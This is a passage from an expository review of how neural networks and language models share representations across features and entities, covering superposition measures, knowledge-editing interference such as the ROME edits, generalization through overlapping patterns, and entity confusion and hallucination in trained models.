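The toy model's argument that overlap does little harm depends on features rarely occurring together. Wang and Sun's formula has no such condition. If the overlap αᵀβ is not zero, an update for Tom Baker changes Tom Smith's representation even when the two names never appear in the same text.

Making both people rarer doesn't reduce the relative interference either. If each appears in a share p of the training examples, the intended movement of Tom Smith's representation and the unwanted movement caused by Tom Baker both accumulate in proportion to p. For gradients of equal length, the ratio of unwanted to intended movement stays at αᵀβ/‖α‖².

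A network can read two features without error even though they interfere with each other during learning. Suppose it stores them as h and −h. If they never occur together, a ReLU can separate them perfectly. But if the next layer multiplies the hidden vector by a weight matrix, a training step that moves the matrix's output for one feature moves its output for the other by the same distance in the opposite direction. In the pentagon, the overlaps of −0.81 cause no error when the network reads a single feature, but they cause more mixing during learning than the overlaps of 0.31.

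The toy model mostly avoids this problem because its input already has a separate number for each feature. Training on an example that contains only feature 1 leaves the direction of feature 2 unchanged unless some interference gets past the ReLU, in which case the update pushes the two directions apart. In this respect, the toy model is closer to Wang and Sun's models with one embedding per entity, which reversed facts well, than to those that had to build entities from shared name tokens. We can therefore infer little from its success about whether entanglement harms learning in a network that has to decode names.

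In real networks, a ReLU that sends two features to different hidden units may also reduce the mixing. Any reduction applies only to the weights above the ReLU, so the amount of mixing can differ between weight matrices.

Recent work on continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another, tries to connect overlap between features with forgetting. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) uses artificial features with known identities so that researchers can track each one's overlap as the network learns and forgets. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) relates forgetting to the capacity allocated to each feature, meaning how cleanly the network can distinguish it from the others. It also credits Hu and colleagues with suggesting earlier that superposition is a main cause of interference when people edit a language model's facts one after another.

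### Measuring superposition

Elhage and colleagues could measure capacity directly because they knew the direction of every feature. They defined the fraction of a dimension that feature i receives as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1, each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and each corner of a pentagon scores 2/5. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at such fractions. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these neat shapes were partly a peculiarity of their model. Shi and colleagues give some support for this suspicion: a toy model with a different loss, studied by Scherlis and others, tends to put many features into one large shared block instead.

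This score describes only the geometry, and overlapping directions are of little use if the network can't tell the features apart. Suppose three features have directions at 120° to each other. A ReLU recovers any one of them exactly when it is present alone, but if all three are present at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero. The hidden vector is then the same as for an empty input, so no readout can distinguish the two. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition as overlap between directions that still allows each feature to be recovered to within a chosen error. They measure it as the number of recoverable features per dimension. For the two rare features in one dimension, this number is 2 with a ReLU, but 0 with a linear readout unless one tolerates losing half the variance.

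In a trained language model, nobody has a list of the features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. They calculate each entry's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and then a number of effective features:

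F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four entries with equal shares count as 4 effective features. If one entry has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, they count as only 2.6. Dividing the number of effective features, F, by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition.

On 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, this estimate correlated at 0.94 with values computed directly from the models' weights. In an early MLP layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 dictionary entries were active. Bereska and colleagues give two different figures for the number of effective features in that layer, 5,600 and about 10,000, the latter being 20 times the number of neurons. By either figure, the layer stores far more features than it has neurons, if the dictionary entries are features the network actually uses. But the count depends on the autoencoder, and a large dictionary with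 weak constraints can split one feature into many. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks measured with identical settings rather than relying on absolute counts.

The measure has two further limits as a guide to interference. It counts features without comparing their directions, so it can't show which concepts interfere. It also gives little weight to rare features, which, according to the toy model, should share dimensions most readily.

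Bereska and colleagues also found networks that did not superpose their features when they had too few dimensions. They compressed small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence, which had about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. With fewer dimensions than features, performance worsened and eventually collapsed. Bereska and colleagues think this happened because these tasks use most of their features on every input. This fits the toy model, in which features share dimensions only when they are sparse. But they had expected superposition and proposed the explanation afterwards, so it still needs to be tested by varying sparsity directly.

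### What training changes

Several recent experiments show that superposition also depends on the training procedure, so it is not only a response to a shortage of dimensions. The number of features, their sparsity and the width of the hidden vector are therefore not enough to predict it. Width still clearly matters, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calculates that the width needed to represent every feature rises with the number active per input.

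Weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights towards zero during training, also affects overlap. In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the network represented nearly all the features, far more than it had dimensions, when weight decay was weak, but only about as many as it had dimensions when weight decay was strong. The amount of overlap can therefore vary greatly at the same width, depending on how much weight decay developers choose.

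Researchers can also mistake the effects of too little training for a shortage of dimensions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the toy experiments with 20 hidden dimensions and at first found apparent superposition even where every feature could have had its own dimension. This happened because rare features appear in few training examples, so the network learns them slowly. After 8,000 training steps instead of 1,500, every feature had its own dimension. Rare entities in a language model might be undertrained in a similar way, and researchers couldn't tell from a single snapshot of their representations whether the cause was unfinished training or too few dimensions.

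Researchers have also tested adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered slightly to make it fail. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs, because small amounts of interference from many features can add up to a large error. If that is the main cause, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found that it did in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, because the networks dropped features. When 30 features were strong and 70 were weak, the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones.

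That result is less surprising given the sizes involved. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the alterations could be about five times as large as a weak feature's maximum value, so keeping the weak ones had little benefit. Elimadi also limited the experiment to the range of sparsity where adversarial training consistently made networks drop more features.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training had mixed effects on the number of effective features in image classifiers. On simple tasks with plenty of neurons, the number rose, sometimes doubling. On ten-class tasks, it fell by up to 60%, except in sufficiently wide networks, where it rose. The toy result therefore doesn't hold for all trained networks, and a network can become more robust while its measured superposition increases.

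## The view that shared units are mostly useful

A third view is that overlap does more good than harm, because it lets a network apply what it learns about one thing to similar things. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* describes this as automatic generalization, in which changing the weights to add a fact about one concept also changes what the network has stored about concepts with similar patterns. The entanglement that Wang and Sun describe works the same way, but they expect it to spread errors.

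### How a fact spreads from one bird to another

Suppose a network represents four animals with six hidden units. One unit is active for all animals, one for all birds, and each animal also has a unit of its own:

- Robin: (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- Canary: (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0)
- Sparrow: (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0)
- Salmon: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)

The output for "has hollow bones" is a weighted sum of the active units, and all the weights start at 0. Training the network on the sparrow until its output is 1 changes only the weights from the sparrow's three active units. These weights change equally, so each ends at 1/3. Robins and canaries each share two of those units, so their outputs rise to 0.67, although the training included nothing about their bones.

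The salmon's output also rises, to 0.33, but mixed training can correct this mistake. If training alternates between the sparrow, with a target of 1, and the salmon, with a target of 0, the weights settle at (0.2, 0.4, 0, 0, 0.4, −0.2). The salmon's output is then 0, while robins and canaries still get 0.6, mostly through the bird unit.

The same arithmetic can produce a false generalization. Let Tom Smith be (1, 1, 0) and Adam Smith be (1, 0, 1), where the first unit stands for the surname. Training the network on the fact that Tom Smith is a surgeon raises the "surgeon" output to 1 for him and to 0.5 for Adam Smith, who may be a baker. More training can correct this only if the data include Adam Smith's occupation.

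The value of overlap between concept representations depends on whether the concepts are related in meaning or just happen to share a name. Overlap between two kinds of bird is useful because knowing that an animal is a bird helps predict what its bones are like. Overlap between two people with the same surname is less useful, since a surname is a poor guide to a person's job.

### Learning which concepts should overlap

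The bird example assumes suitable patterns, but a network can learn them. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, demonstrated this with a small network designed by the psychologist David Rumelhart. The network has a separate input unit for each concept, so the inputs don't overlap. Given a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", it has to activate the correct completions: "grow", "move" and "fly". A layer of eight units between the input and output represents the concept.

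The network was trained on all its facts, mixed together, for 500 passes. After 25 passes, the similarities between its patterns were essentially random, and the oak's pattern was closer to the canary's than to the pine's. By 200 passes the network had separated plants from animals, and by 500 it had also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish. Within each group, the concepts' patterns came to overlap because the concepts required similar answers.

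McClelland and colleagues then added a sparrow. The only new facts they trained the network on were the sparrow's categories, which they mixed with the old facts. The network's pattern for the sparrow became close to those for the robin and the canary. It could then answer questions about what a sparrow has and can do, without any training on those facts. Where the robin and the canary differed, its answer for the sparrow was in between.

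The overlap in this network follows meaning, but its inputs made that easier. Names given to a language model can share tokens by accident, so the model may have to undo that overlap before it can develop useful overlap.

### When interference helps a network read a feature

Overlap can also help after training has ended. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that interference can be constructive between features that often occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do in real text. Constructive interference moves the reading of a feature towards its correct value. The toy model of superposition instead treats interference as noise, which makes sense if features occur independently.

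They use the same design as the toy model, in which the reconstruction of feature i is

f̂ᵢ = σ(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fᵢ is the feature's true value, wᵢ its direction, bᵢ a bias and σ a ReLU. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference.

Suppose that two features always occur together and the network has only one dimension. It can store both as 0.71, so that each has a squared length of 0.5 and their overlap is also 0.5. When both are present, the reading for each is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and half of the correct answer comes from interference. But if one ever occurs alone, both readings are 0.5, so they don't identify which feature is present.

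Prieto and colleagues give a general condition under which interference supports the signal perfectly in a network without a ReLU. The covariance matrix of the features must have rank at most m, the number of dimensions in the network, which means that the features vary in no more than m independent ways. The interference on feature i then equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, which is exactly the part of the signal that the feature's own direction doesn't supply. Real text meets this condition only approximately, and the remaining errors can make absent words seem present. A ReLU with a negative bias can suppress these errors.

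Weight decay favours constructive interference because it penalizes large weights. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a squared length of about 1 for every feature, or about 10,000 in total for 10,000 words, while sharing 1,000 dimensions requires a total of only 1,000. When features are correlated, a network under strong weight decay can therefore share dimensions using smaller weights, rather than drop features as the toy models did.

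Prieto and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia text. Each sample recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. When the network compressed these samples to 200 dimensions, it grouped words by meaning. The groups were weaker at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. The months formed a circle in calendar order, and seasonal words were near the months they occur with.

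The network reconstructed "Christmas" as only 0.2 when it was the sole word in the input. Interference from other words brought the reconstruction closer to 1 in 81% of the test samples that contained it. The same was true of 81% of the samples with "Beatles", which the network could hardly reconstruct alone. Weather terms helped the network reconstruct "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in every test sample that contained it, but because the network relied on this context, it could not recover the word in an unusual one.

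The network still relied heavily on filtering. With 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words to the chosen standard, but another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout. Even words that the network reconstructed badly were positioned near related words, so a concept's position near related ones doesn't show that the network has stored it accurately.

The word groups and the circle of months also appeared in a two-layer transformer. But Prieto and colleagues trained it to list the words that had already occurred, a task closer to compression than to ordinary language modelling.

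Constructive interference also requires features to be present together. Overlap could therefore help the network read properties that often go together, such as being a surgeon and having a medical degree, but it can't help with names that exclude each other, such as Tom Smith and Adam Smith.

### Fast and slow learning

McClelland and colleagues also taught Rumelhart's network about penguins, which are birds that can swim but not fly. When they trained it on these facts alone, it learned them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. Its answers about other birds worsened most, while its answers about fish improved slightly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, the network learned much more slowly but with very little interference. So even when concepts share units because they have similar meanings, learning an exception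 can cause interference if the network isn't also trained on the old facts.

McClelland and colleagues suggested that the mammalian brain handles French's trade-off between forgetting and generalization with two complementary learning systems. The neocortex uses overlapping patterns and learns slowly, which suits it to finding what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus uses sparse patterns that stand for particular combinations of things, so it can store a single event quickly. It later reactivates recent memories, including during sleep, so that the neocortex learns them gradually, mixed with other experience.

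They give a statistical reason for slow learning. Take a weight w that tracks how often two units are active together:

Δw = ε(aᵢaⱼ − w)

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the two units and ε is the learning rate. If ε is 1, each new example replaces everything that came before. If ε is 0.01, a new example counts for 1%, and the weight reflects an average over roughly the last hundred examples. A small learning rate therefore works for learning stable patterns but is useless for remembering something that happens once.

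Evidence from brain damage fits this account. Damage to the hippocampus and nearby regions disrupts recent memories but tends to spare old ones. In two studies of rats, lesions made within a day of an experience left performance at chance, while later lesions did much less harm. The hippocampus also has a far smaller share of its neurons active at once than the region that supplies its input, which reduces overlap. O'Reilly and Norman call this effect pattern separation in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*.

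A single fact can be partly regular and partly arbitrary, so dividing the work between two systems doesn't mean dividing facts into two kinds. McClelland and colleagues use the word "pint" as an example. Its "i" has an unusual sound, but the other letters follow the normal rules, and a completely separate entry for the word would not use those rules. Facts about people are similar. The name of Tom Smith's wife is arbitrary, but much else about him follows from his being a surgeon.

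People, however, sometimes learn two tasks better by practising them one at a time than by mixing them. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* re-analyses an experiment in which volunteers accepted or rejected pictures of trees in two gardens. The right choice depended on how leafy the tree was in one garden and on how many branches it had in the other. People who practised one garden at a time did better on a later mixed test than people whose practice was mixed from the start.

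### Transfer and interference in people and networks

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) directly compared the benefits and costs of sharing. They tested 305 people and trained a matching network for each. Each person and network learned where six plants grow on a circular map in summer and in winter. Every plant's winter position was the same angle from its summer position, for example 120° clockwise. After 120 trials, the learners moved on to six new plants, and after another 120 they returned to the first six. The angle for the second set was the same as for the first, 30° different (the Near group) or 180° different (the Far group).

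Holton and colleagues measured transfer by how well accuracy held up when the new plants appeared, scoring a perfect answer as 1 and an answer on the opposite side of the circle as 0. People's accuracy held up better in the Near group than in the Far group, by about 0.18. But when they returned to the first plants, people in the Near group were about 20 percentage points more likely to use the second angle by mistake. The networks showed a more extreme version of the same pattern, forgetting the first angle completely in the Near condition and not at all in the Far condition.

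The networks' hidden layers explain the difference. Each plant had its own input unit, so any overlap between the two sets came from learning. In the Near condition, the networks represented both sets in the same two-dimensional plane. In the Far condition, they learned more slowly and, without being programmed to separate the sets, placed the second in a plane at right angles to the first.

Part of the transfer result follows from the task's design. A learner who keeps using the old angle is wrong by 30° in the Near condition and by 180° in the Far condition, so accuracy has to fall further in the Far condition. Comparing learners within the Near group avoids this problem. Holton and colleagues divided that group into "lumpers", who used the second angle when they returned to the first plants, and "splitters", who went back to the first angle. They also trained "rich" networks, which start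 with small weights and develop compact shared patterns, and "lazy" networks, which start with larger weights and keep their patterns more distinct.

| | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the new plants appeared | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Winter accuracy for a plant without winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy for individual summer positions | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

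Lumpers were better at applying the rule to a plant whose winter position they had never seen, but worse at remembering individual positions. Rich networks differed from lazy ones in the same two ways. Holton and colleagues did not record brain activity, so the similarity they found between people and networks is only in behaviour. Their main networks were linear and had only two layers, although the main effects also appeared in networks with ReLUs.

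*The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, a related study of people and a network, reports faster learning when two tasks had identical dimensions and similar structures, but interference when the dimensions were similar but not identical. Together, the two studies suggest that sharing is most harmful between things that are nearly alike, which are also the things there is most reason to represent together.

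### The reply from the first view

Wang and Sun object only to the effect of shared structure during learning, because that structure also reflects arbitrary features of names. They argue that once a network has recognized two people with similar names, it should store information about each of them independently.

Constructive interference does not challenge this position, because it helps a network read what it has already learned. The bird example is harder to reconcile with the position. The network learns a fact about the robin because an update for the sparrow changes weights used for both birds. Training that never mixed updates in any layer would not produce this kind of generalization.

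The experiments behind the two views can't settle the disagreement, because each involved only one kind of overlap. Wang and Sun's names overlapped only by accident, while the concepts in Rumelhart's network overlapped only because their meanings were similar.

The two views are compatible if a network separates names in its lower layers and shares units for meaning higher up. Wang and Sun's derivation concerns the recognition module, where patterns still depend on names, while the bird example concerns layers that use the finished concept. Their version with a memory layer roughly follows this plan, with names separated in the recognition module and ordinary transformer layers above it. But they acknowledge that it relies on each name standing for a different concept, and would impede learning where two names mean the same thing. If one document mentions "Tom Smith" and another "Thomas Smith",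 a network that keeps the names apart has to learn about him separately under each name.

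## Do entities with similar names get confused in trained models?

Wang and Sun invented the names they used, so they could raise the multiplicity and observe reversal getting worse. In a model trained on real text, nobody controls which names occur or how often. To show that overlap makes such a model confuse entities, researchers have to find shared directions, find wrong answers, and show that the shared directions cause the wrong answers, and few studies do all three.

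One study that comes close to answering this question is about knowledge editing, which changes a fact in a trained model by adjusting its weights directly. By 2024, the leading methods could make a single edit, but dozens or hundreds of edits in a row left a model unusable. Hu and colleagues argued that the fundamental reason was overlap between stored facts.

### What one edit does to other facts

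The methods they examined build on ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME treats the output matrix W of an MLP layer as a linear associative memory. To edit a fact about an entity with key kᵢ, it changes W so that kᵢ returns a new value vᵢ, while keeping the total change to all other outputs as small as possible. The solution is

Ŵ = W + δᵢ(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

Here δᵢ = vᵢ − Wkᵢ is the difference between the new value and the old one. The matrix C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the stored keys, measures how strongly each pair of hidden units is active together. Hu and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text.

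Reading the new matrix with kᵢ gives vᵢ, as intended. Reading it with another entity's key, kⱼ, gives the old value plus p(kᵢ, kⱼ)δᵢ, where

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

After n edits, the unwanted changes to fact j add up to

Δⱼ = Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ)δᵢ

If fact j is itself the result of an edit, the sum covers only later edits, so the oldest edits suffer most.

The coefficient p is the dot product of a key with the edited key, divided by the squared length of the edited key, with both keys whitened first. Whitening multiplies every key by C^(−1/2) so that the keys vary equally in all directions. This shrinks directions that almost all keys share and stretches rarely used ones. Two keys therefore overlap after whitening only if they share rarely used directions.

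In the earlier example, Tom Smith's key was (1, 0) and Tom Baker's was (0.5, 0.87), and a simple update for Tom Smith changed Tom Baker's value by 0.5u. With C computed from these two keys, ROME adds u(1, −0.58) to the grid instead. Multiplying this by Tom Smith's key gives u, and multiplying it by Tom Baker's gives 0, so p is 0 even though the cosine is 0.5. ROME can't protect every fact this way once there are more keys than dimensions.

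### How much overlap there is

Hu and colleagues measured p in eleven models from the GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-J and Llama families, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They used CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements, and randomly chose 128 facts that all the models completed correctly. For each fact, they recorded the key at the last token of the subject's name in every layer, then computed p for every pair of facts.

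Most values were close to zero, but some were much larger in every layer of every model. Hu and colleagues take the peak at zero as a sign that models store facts as separately as their size allows. But whitening alone brings typical pairs of keys close to right angles. In the last layer of two Llama models, the angles clustered around 90° after whitening but not before.

Overlap is also reported to fall as models grow, based on kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and a few extreme values. Within each family, larger models tended to have higher kurtosis, and within each model, earlier layers had higher kurtosis than later ones. But kurtosis can rise without any improvement in the worst pairs. Suppose 1% of pairs have an overlap of 1 and the rest have overlaps of 0.1 or −0.1. If those small overlaps shrink to 0.01 and −0.01, kurtosis rises from about 25 to about 96,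 while the worst pairs still have an overlap of 1.

Something similar happened in the first layer, layer 0. The value of p depends on which fact in a pair one edits, so the table gives the larger of the two values. Hu and colleagues list only the 20 highest values for each model, so some entries are upper limits.

| Pair | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky, Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
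| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov, Nikolay Nekrasov | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1, Windows 8.1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Windows 2000, Windows Server 2012 | 0.71 | 0.35 or less | 0.07 or less |
| Windows 2000, Honda S2000 | 0.61 or less | 0.41 | 0.13 |

GPT-J, the larger model, separated most facts better, but seven pairs were completely merged, with an overlap of 1.00. The next highest overlap was 0.13.

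### The two Vladimirs

When Hu and colleagues edited a model to give Mayakovsky's native language as French, it also gave French as Bukovsky's. The unedited model had correctly given Russian for both men. The shared direction caused the wrong answer about Bukovsky, though this interference occurred during an update.

In Hu and colleagues' data, all seven of the merged pairs in GPT-J share an ending: "-ovsky", "-ov", "-baud" (Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud), ".1", "Croatia", "Afghanistan" and "Washington". The "Washington" pair is the University of Washington matched with itself in two differently worded statements. The shared endings suggest a simpler explanation for the overlap than the one Hu and colleagues give. They think such pairs overlap because they are closely related in meaning, as with two men who were both native speakers of Russian.

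Similarity in meaning, by contrast, predicts the overlaps poorly. Mayakovsky and Nekrasov were both poets and native speakers of Russian, but their overlap in GPT-J was at most 0.07. Windows 2000 overlapped more with a Honda sports car than with another version of Windows.

GPT-J's design explains why the overlap can be exactly 1. Its first MLP runs in parallel with the first attention layer, so it receives only the embedding of the current token. If two names end in the same token, their keys at layer 0 must be identical, whatever comes before. In GPT-2, the first MLP comes after attention, and the embedding includes the token's position, so the keys for the same pairs can differ slightly. Hu and colleagues don't list the tokens, but "Mayakovsky" and "Bukovsky" probably end in the same one, because different final tokens would be very unlikely to produce overlaps of exactly 1.

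The edit to Mayakovsky therefore probably changed how the model represents a fragment of his surname. If so, it should also have affected people with no connection to Russia whose names end in that fragment. An edit to Mayakovsky at layer 0 should not change the native language the model gives for Nekrasov, even though Nekrasov has more in common with Mayakovsky than Bukovsky does. Testing this doesn't require a new model.

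### Do deeper layers separate the names?

Networks combine the tokens of a word in their early layers, so overlap at layer 0 is weak evidence of whether a model later confuses the people. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case, in which different entities have exactly the same name. They took mentions from about 160,000 sentences and scored how well each entity's hidden states formed a separate cluster. In Llama 2-7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed at layer 0 but clearly separate by layer 8.

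Two choices by Sakata and colleagues made the entities easier to separate. They gave the model each sentence twice and used the second mention, so the model had already read the words that followed the name. They also reduced the hidden states to 20 dimensions with a method that picks the directions in which labelled groups differ most. Their result shows that the model contains the information needed to tell the entities apart, but the full hidden states may still overlap considerably.

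Sakata and colleagues then tested whether better separation leads to better answers. They inserted the hidden state for a name such as San Diego into a question asking whether it referred to San Diego or San Francisco. Llama 2-13B answered correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between an entity's separation and the model's accuracy was only about 0.18, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in accuracy. They did not change the separation to see whether the answers changed, so even this weak link may not be causal.

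Models also make the opposite mistake of treating one entity as several. Llama 2-7B gave the same answer under different names 71% of the time for 20 organizations whose alternative names were similar, but only 39% of the time for 20 organizations whose names differed greatly.

Overlap between similar names can persist in later layers. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports that the average cosine between the keys of different subjects was close to zero in the middle layers of larger models. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a cosine of about 0.5. Editing the model to say that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16 also wrongly changed its answer about the iPhone 11. A second editing method failed in the same way.

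The two phones are better evidence than the two Vladimirs because their names end in different digits, so any overlap can't be due merely to an identical last token. But the overlap could still come from either the names or their meaning, since the phones share a word in their names and most of their properties. A better test would compare two unrelated products with similar names to two similar products with unrelated names.

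### Why repeated edits damage models

Hu and colleagues also edited GPT-J repeatedly and found that its confidence in facts they had not edited fell until the model forgot them. Their formula could explain this, but in this experiment they didn't compare the damage to each fact with that fact's overlap.

The claim that interference accumulates linearly with the number of edits is true only if the unwanted changes point in similar directions. Suppose 1,000 edits of equal size each have an overlap of 0.01 with some other fact. The total unwanted change to that fact is about 0.3 times the size of one edit if the changes point in unrelated directions, and 10 times that size if they all point the same way.

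Later research suggests that repeated edits can change a model's weights in similar directions. In *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026), which studied models that handle both images and text, successive edits kept changing the same core set of weights, and the directions of these changes were mostly positively correlated, especially late in the sequence. Some of the damage may therefore come from how an editing method chooses its updates, in addition to any overlap already in the model.

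Other studies try to reduce the overlap. *AnyEdit++* (2026) deals with long passages, which an editor has to store in several pieces. Cutting the text into pieces of fixed length gave neighbouring pieces very similar keys, so storing one could overwrite another. Cutting it where the next words were surprising made the keys more distinct. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) instead constrains the edited representations to be at right angles. When edits were made in sequence, it beat every method it was compared with on one of three benchmarks and was competitive on the other two. But its sequential version also retrains on stored earlier edits, which would reduce forgetting even without the constraint.

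*Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) studies edits that remove knowledge from models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters. The result depended on the order of the edits, and order mattered more when the edits overlapped more. Some of the removed knowledge came back after later edits.

Ordinary training on new facts gives the clearest evidence that overlap matters. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares four kinds of names for the subjects of the new facts. With 10,000 new facts, the four conditions ranked the same by forgetting as by key overlap, which could be measured before training. When the new subjects had random identifiers instead of realistic names, even a million new facts reduced accuracy on old facts by no more than 4 percentage points.

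The study explains this with a formula much like Wang and Sun's, in which each new fact changes an old answer's score in proportion to the overlap of the two keys. The model forgets a fact when these changes add up to more than the correct answer's lead, so low-confidence facts are at greater risk. Because the researchers chose the names, the experiment is closer to a causal test than a correlation between overlap and errors in an already trained model would be. But realistic names differ from random identifiers in more than overlap, and four conditions would fall into a matching order by chance one time in 24. An experiment that varied the overlap among equally realistic names would be more convincing.

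### Names and roles in a prompt

Models also have to keep entities apart when the facts about them are given in the prompt rather than learned in training. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models with up to about 70 billion parameters on short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They ran a second prompt in which Daisy has a daughter named Eve, and replaced the hidden states at the first "Beth" in the first prompt with those at "Eve".

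If the hidden states at a name contained the fact "has mother Daisy", the model should have called Daisy Eve's mother. It named Alice instead, and treated Carol as Eve's daughter. The copied states had brought Eve's name into Beth's place in the family. Qin and colleagues propose that the hidden states are approximately a sum of two parts:

a(name, role) ≈ φ(name) + ψ(role)

The formula predicts that moving a person from one role to another changes the hidden states by the same amount whatever the person's name. To test this, researchers recorded the hidden states for one name in two roles and subtracted one set from the other, which cancels the name's contribution. They then added the difference to the hidden states for one person in a new prompt and subtracted it from those for another. In most of the models and types of relationship tested, the model then answered as if the two people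 had swapped roles.

These experiments show a causal link between a shared direction and the models' answers, but the sharing is useful. The hidden states for two people in the same role overlap because the role is the same, and the name part still distinguishes them. The larger models answered correctly even when the names were random three-letter strings. Qin and colleagues did not set out to test similar names, but their method could. If the name parts for "Anna" and "Annie" overlap more than those for "Anna" and "Beth", researchers could check whether models confuse Anna and Annie more often, and whether removing the shared part prevents it.

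### Objects that share a colour

Models that represent images have a similar problem when two objects share a property. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns images and captions into vectors and places matching ones close together. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) that the vector for a scene with two objects is approximately the sum of one vector per object. They could therefore edit a scene's vector by, for example, subtracting the vector for a red cube and adding the one for a blue cube.

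Each edit was checked by finding the real scene whose vector was closest to the result. For simple computer-generated scenes, this was always the intended scene when the two original objects had different colours and shapes, but only 38% of the time when they shared a colour or a shape. With a larger version of CLIP, the drop was bigger, from 98% to 10%. The accuracy of a classifier trained to identify the objects in a scene fell less, from 98% to 77% for the smaller version of CLIP.

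Overlap alone isn't enough to produce these failures, though Uselis and colleagues call interference a plausible explanation. Let r, b, c and s be the vectors for red, blue, cube and sphere. If a red cube and a red sphere add up to 2r + c + s, replacing the red cube with a blue one gives r + b + c + s, which still contains the sphere's red. But if the model represents the scene as r + c + s, with red included only once, the same edit gives b + c + s, which no longer contains any red. The failures therefore suggest that the objects' contributions don't add up when they share a property. This would also explain why weaker edits often worked better for such scenes, since they leave some of the red.

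CLIP also makes a well-known error when it compares images with captions. It often can't tell a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere. Uselis and colleagues found that the information about each object survives, which counts against the obvious explanation that the objects' representations overlap. When they subtracted the shared vectors for colours and other single properties from image vectors, a classifier could still identify the objects 85% of the time, compared with 96% before. They think the error arises because CLIP combines properties in a complicated way that varies by object, so its image and text representations don't match for new combinations. Smaller models that they trained from scratch on enough combinations learned to match new ones almost perfectly.

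### Do famous entities crowd out others?

When a language model names the wrong person, it often names someone famous. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that models give false answers more often when competing knowledge is more popular, and that the error rate rises linearly with the logarithm of relative popularity. The paper's hypothesis is that this happens because popular knowledge generalizes too far and suppresses rarer knowledge.

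In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), about 40% to 70% of the wrong entities models named were more popular than the correct ones. In 20% to 40% of the errors, the wrong entity also appeared with the entity in the question more often than the correct one did. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often a random wrong candidate would be more popular than the correct one.

In the 2,925 questions about scientists in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), the wrong candidate was the more famous one 61% of the time, but in only 45% to 57% of the models' errors. Every model had a lower error rate when the wrong candidate was more famous. For one GPT setting, the rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. The study concludes that associations between a person and a particular institution, award or field mislead the models, rather than fame itself. Models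 may also rule out famous scientists more easily because they have learned more about them.

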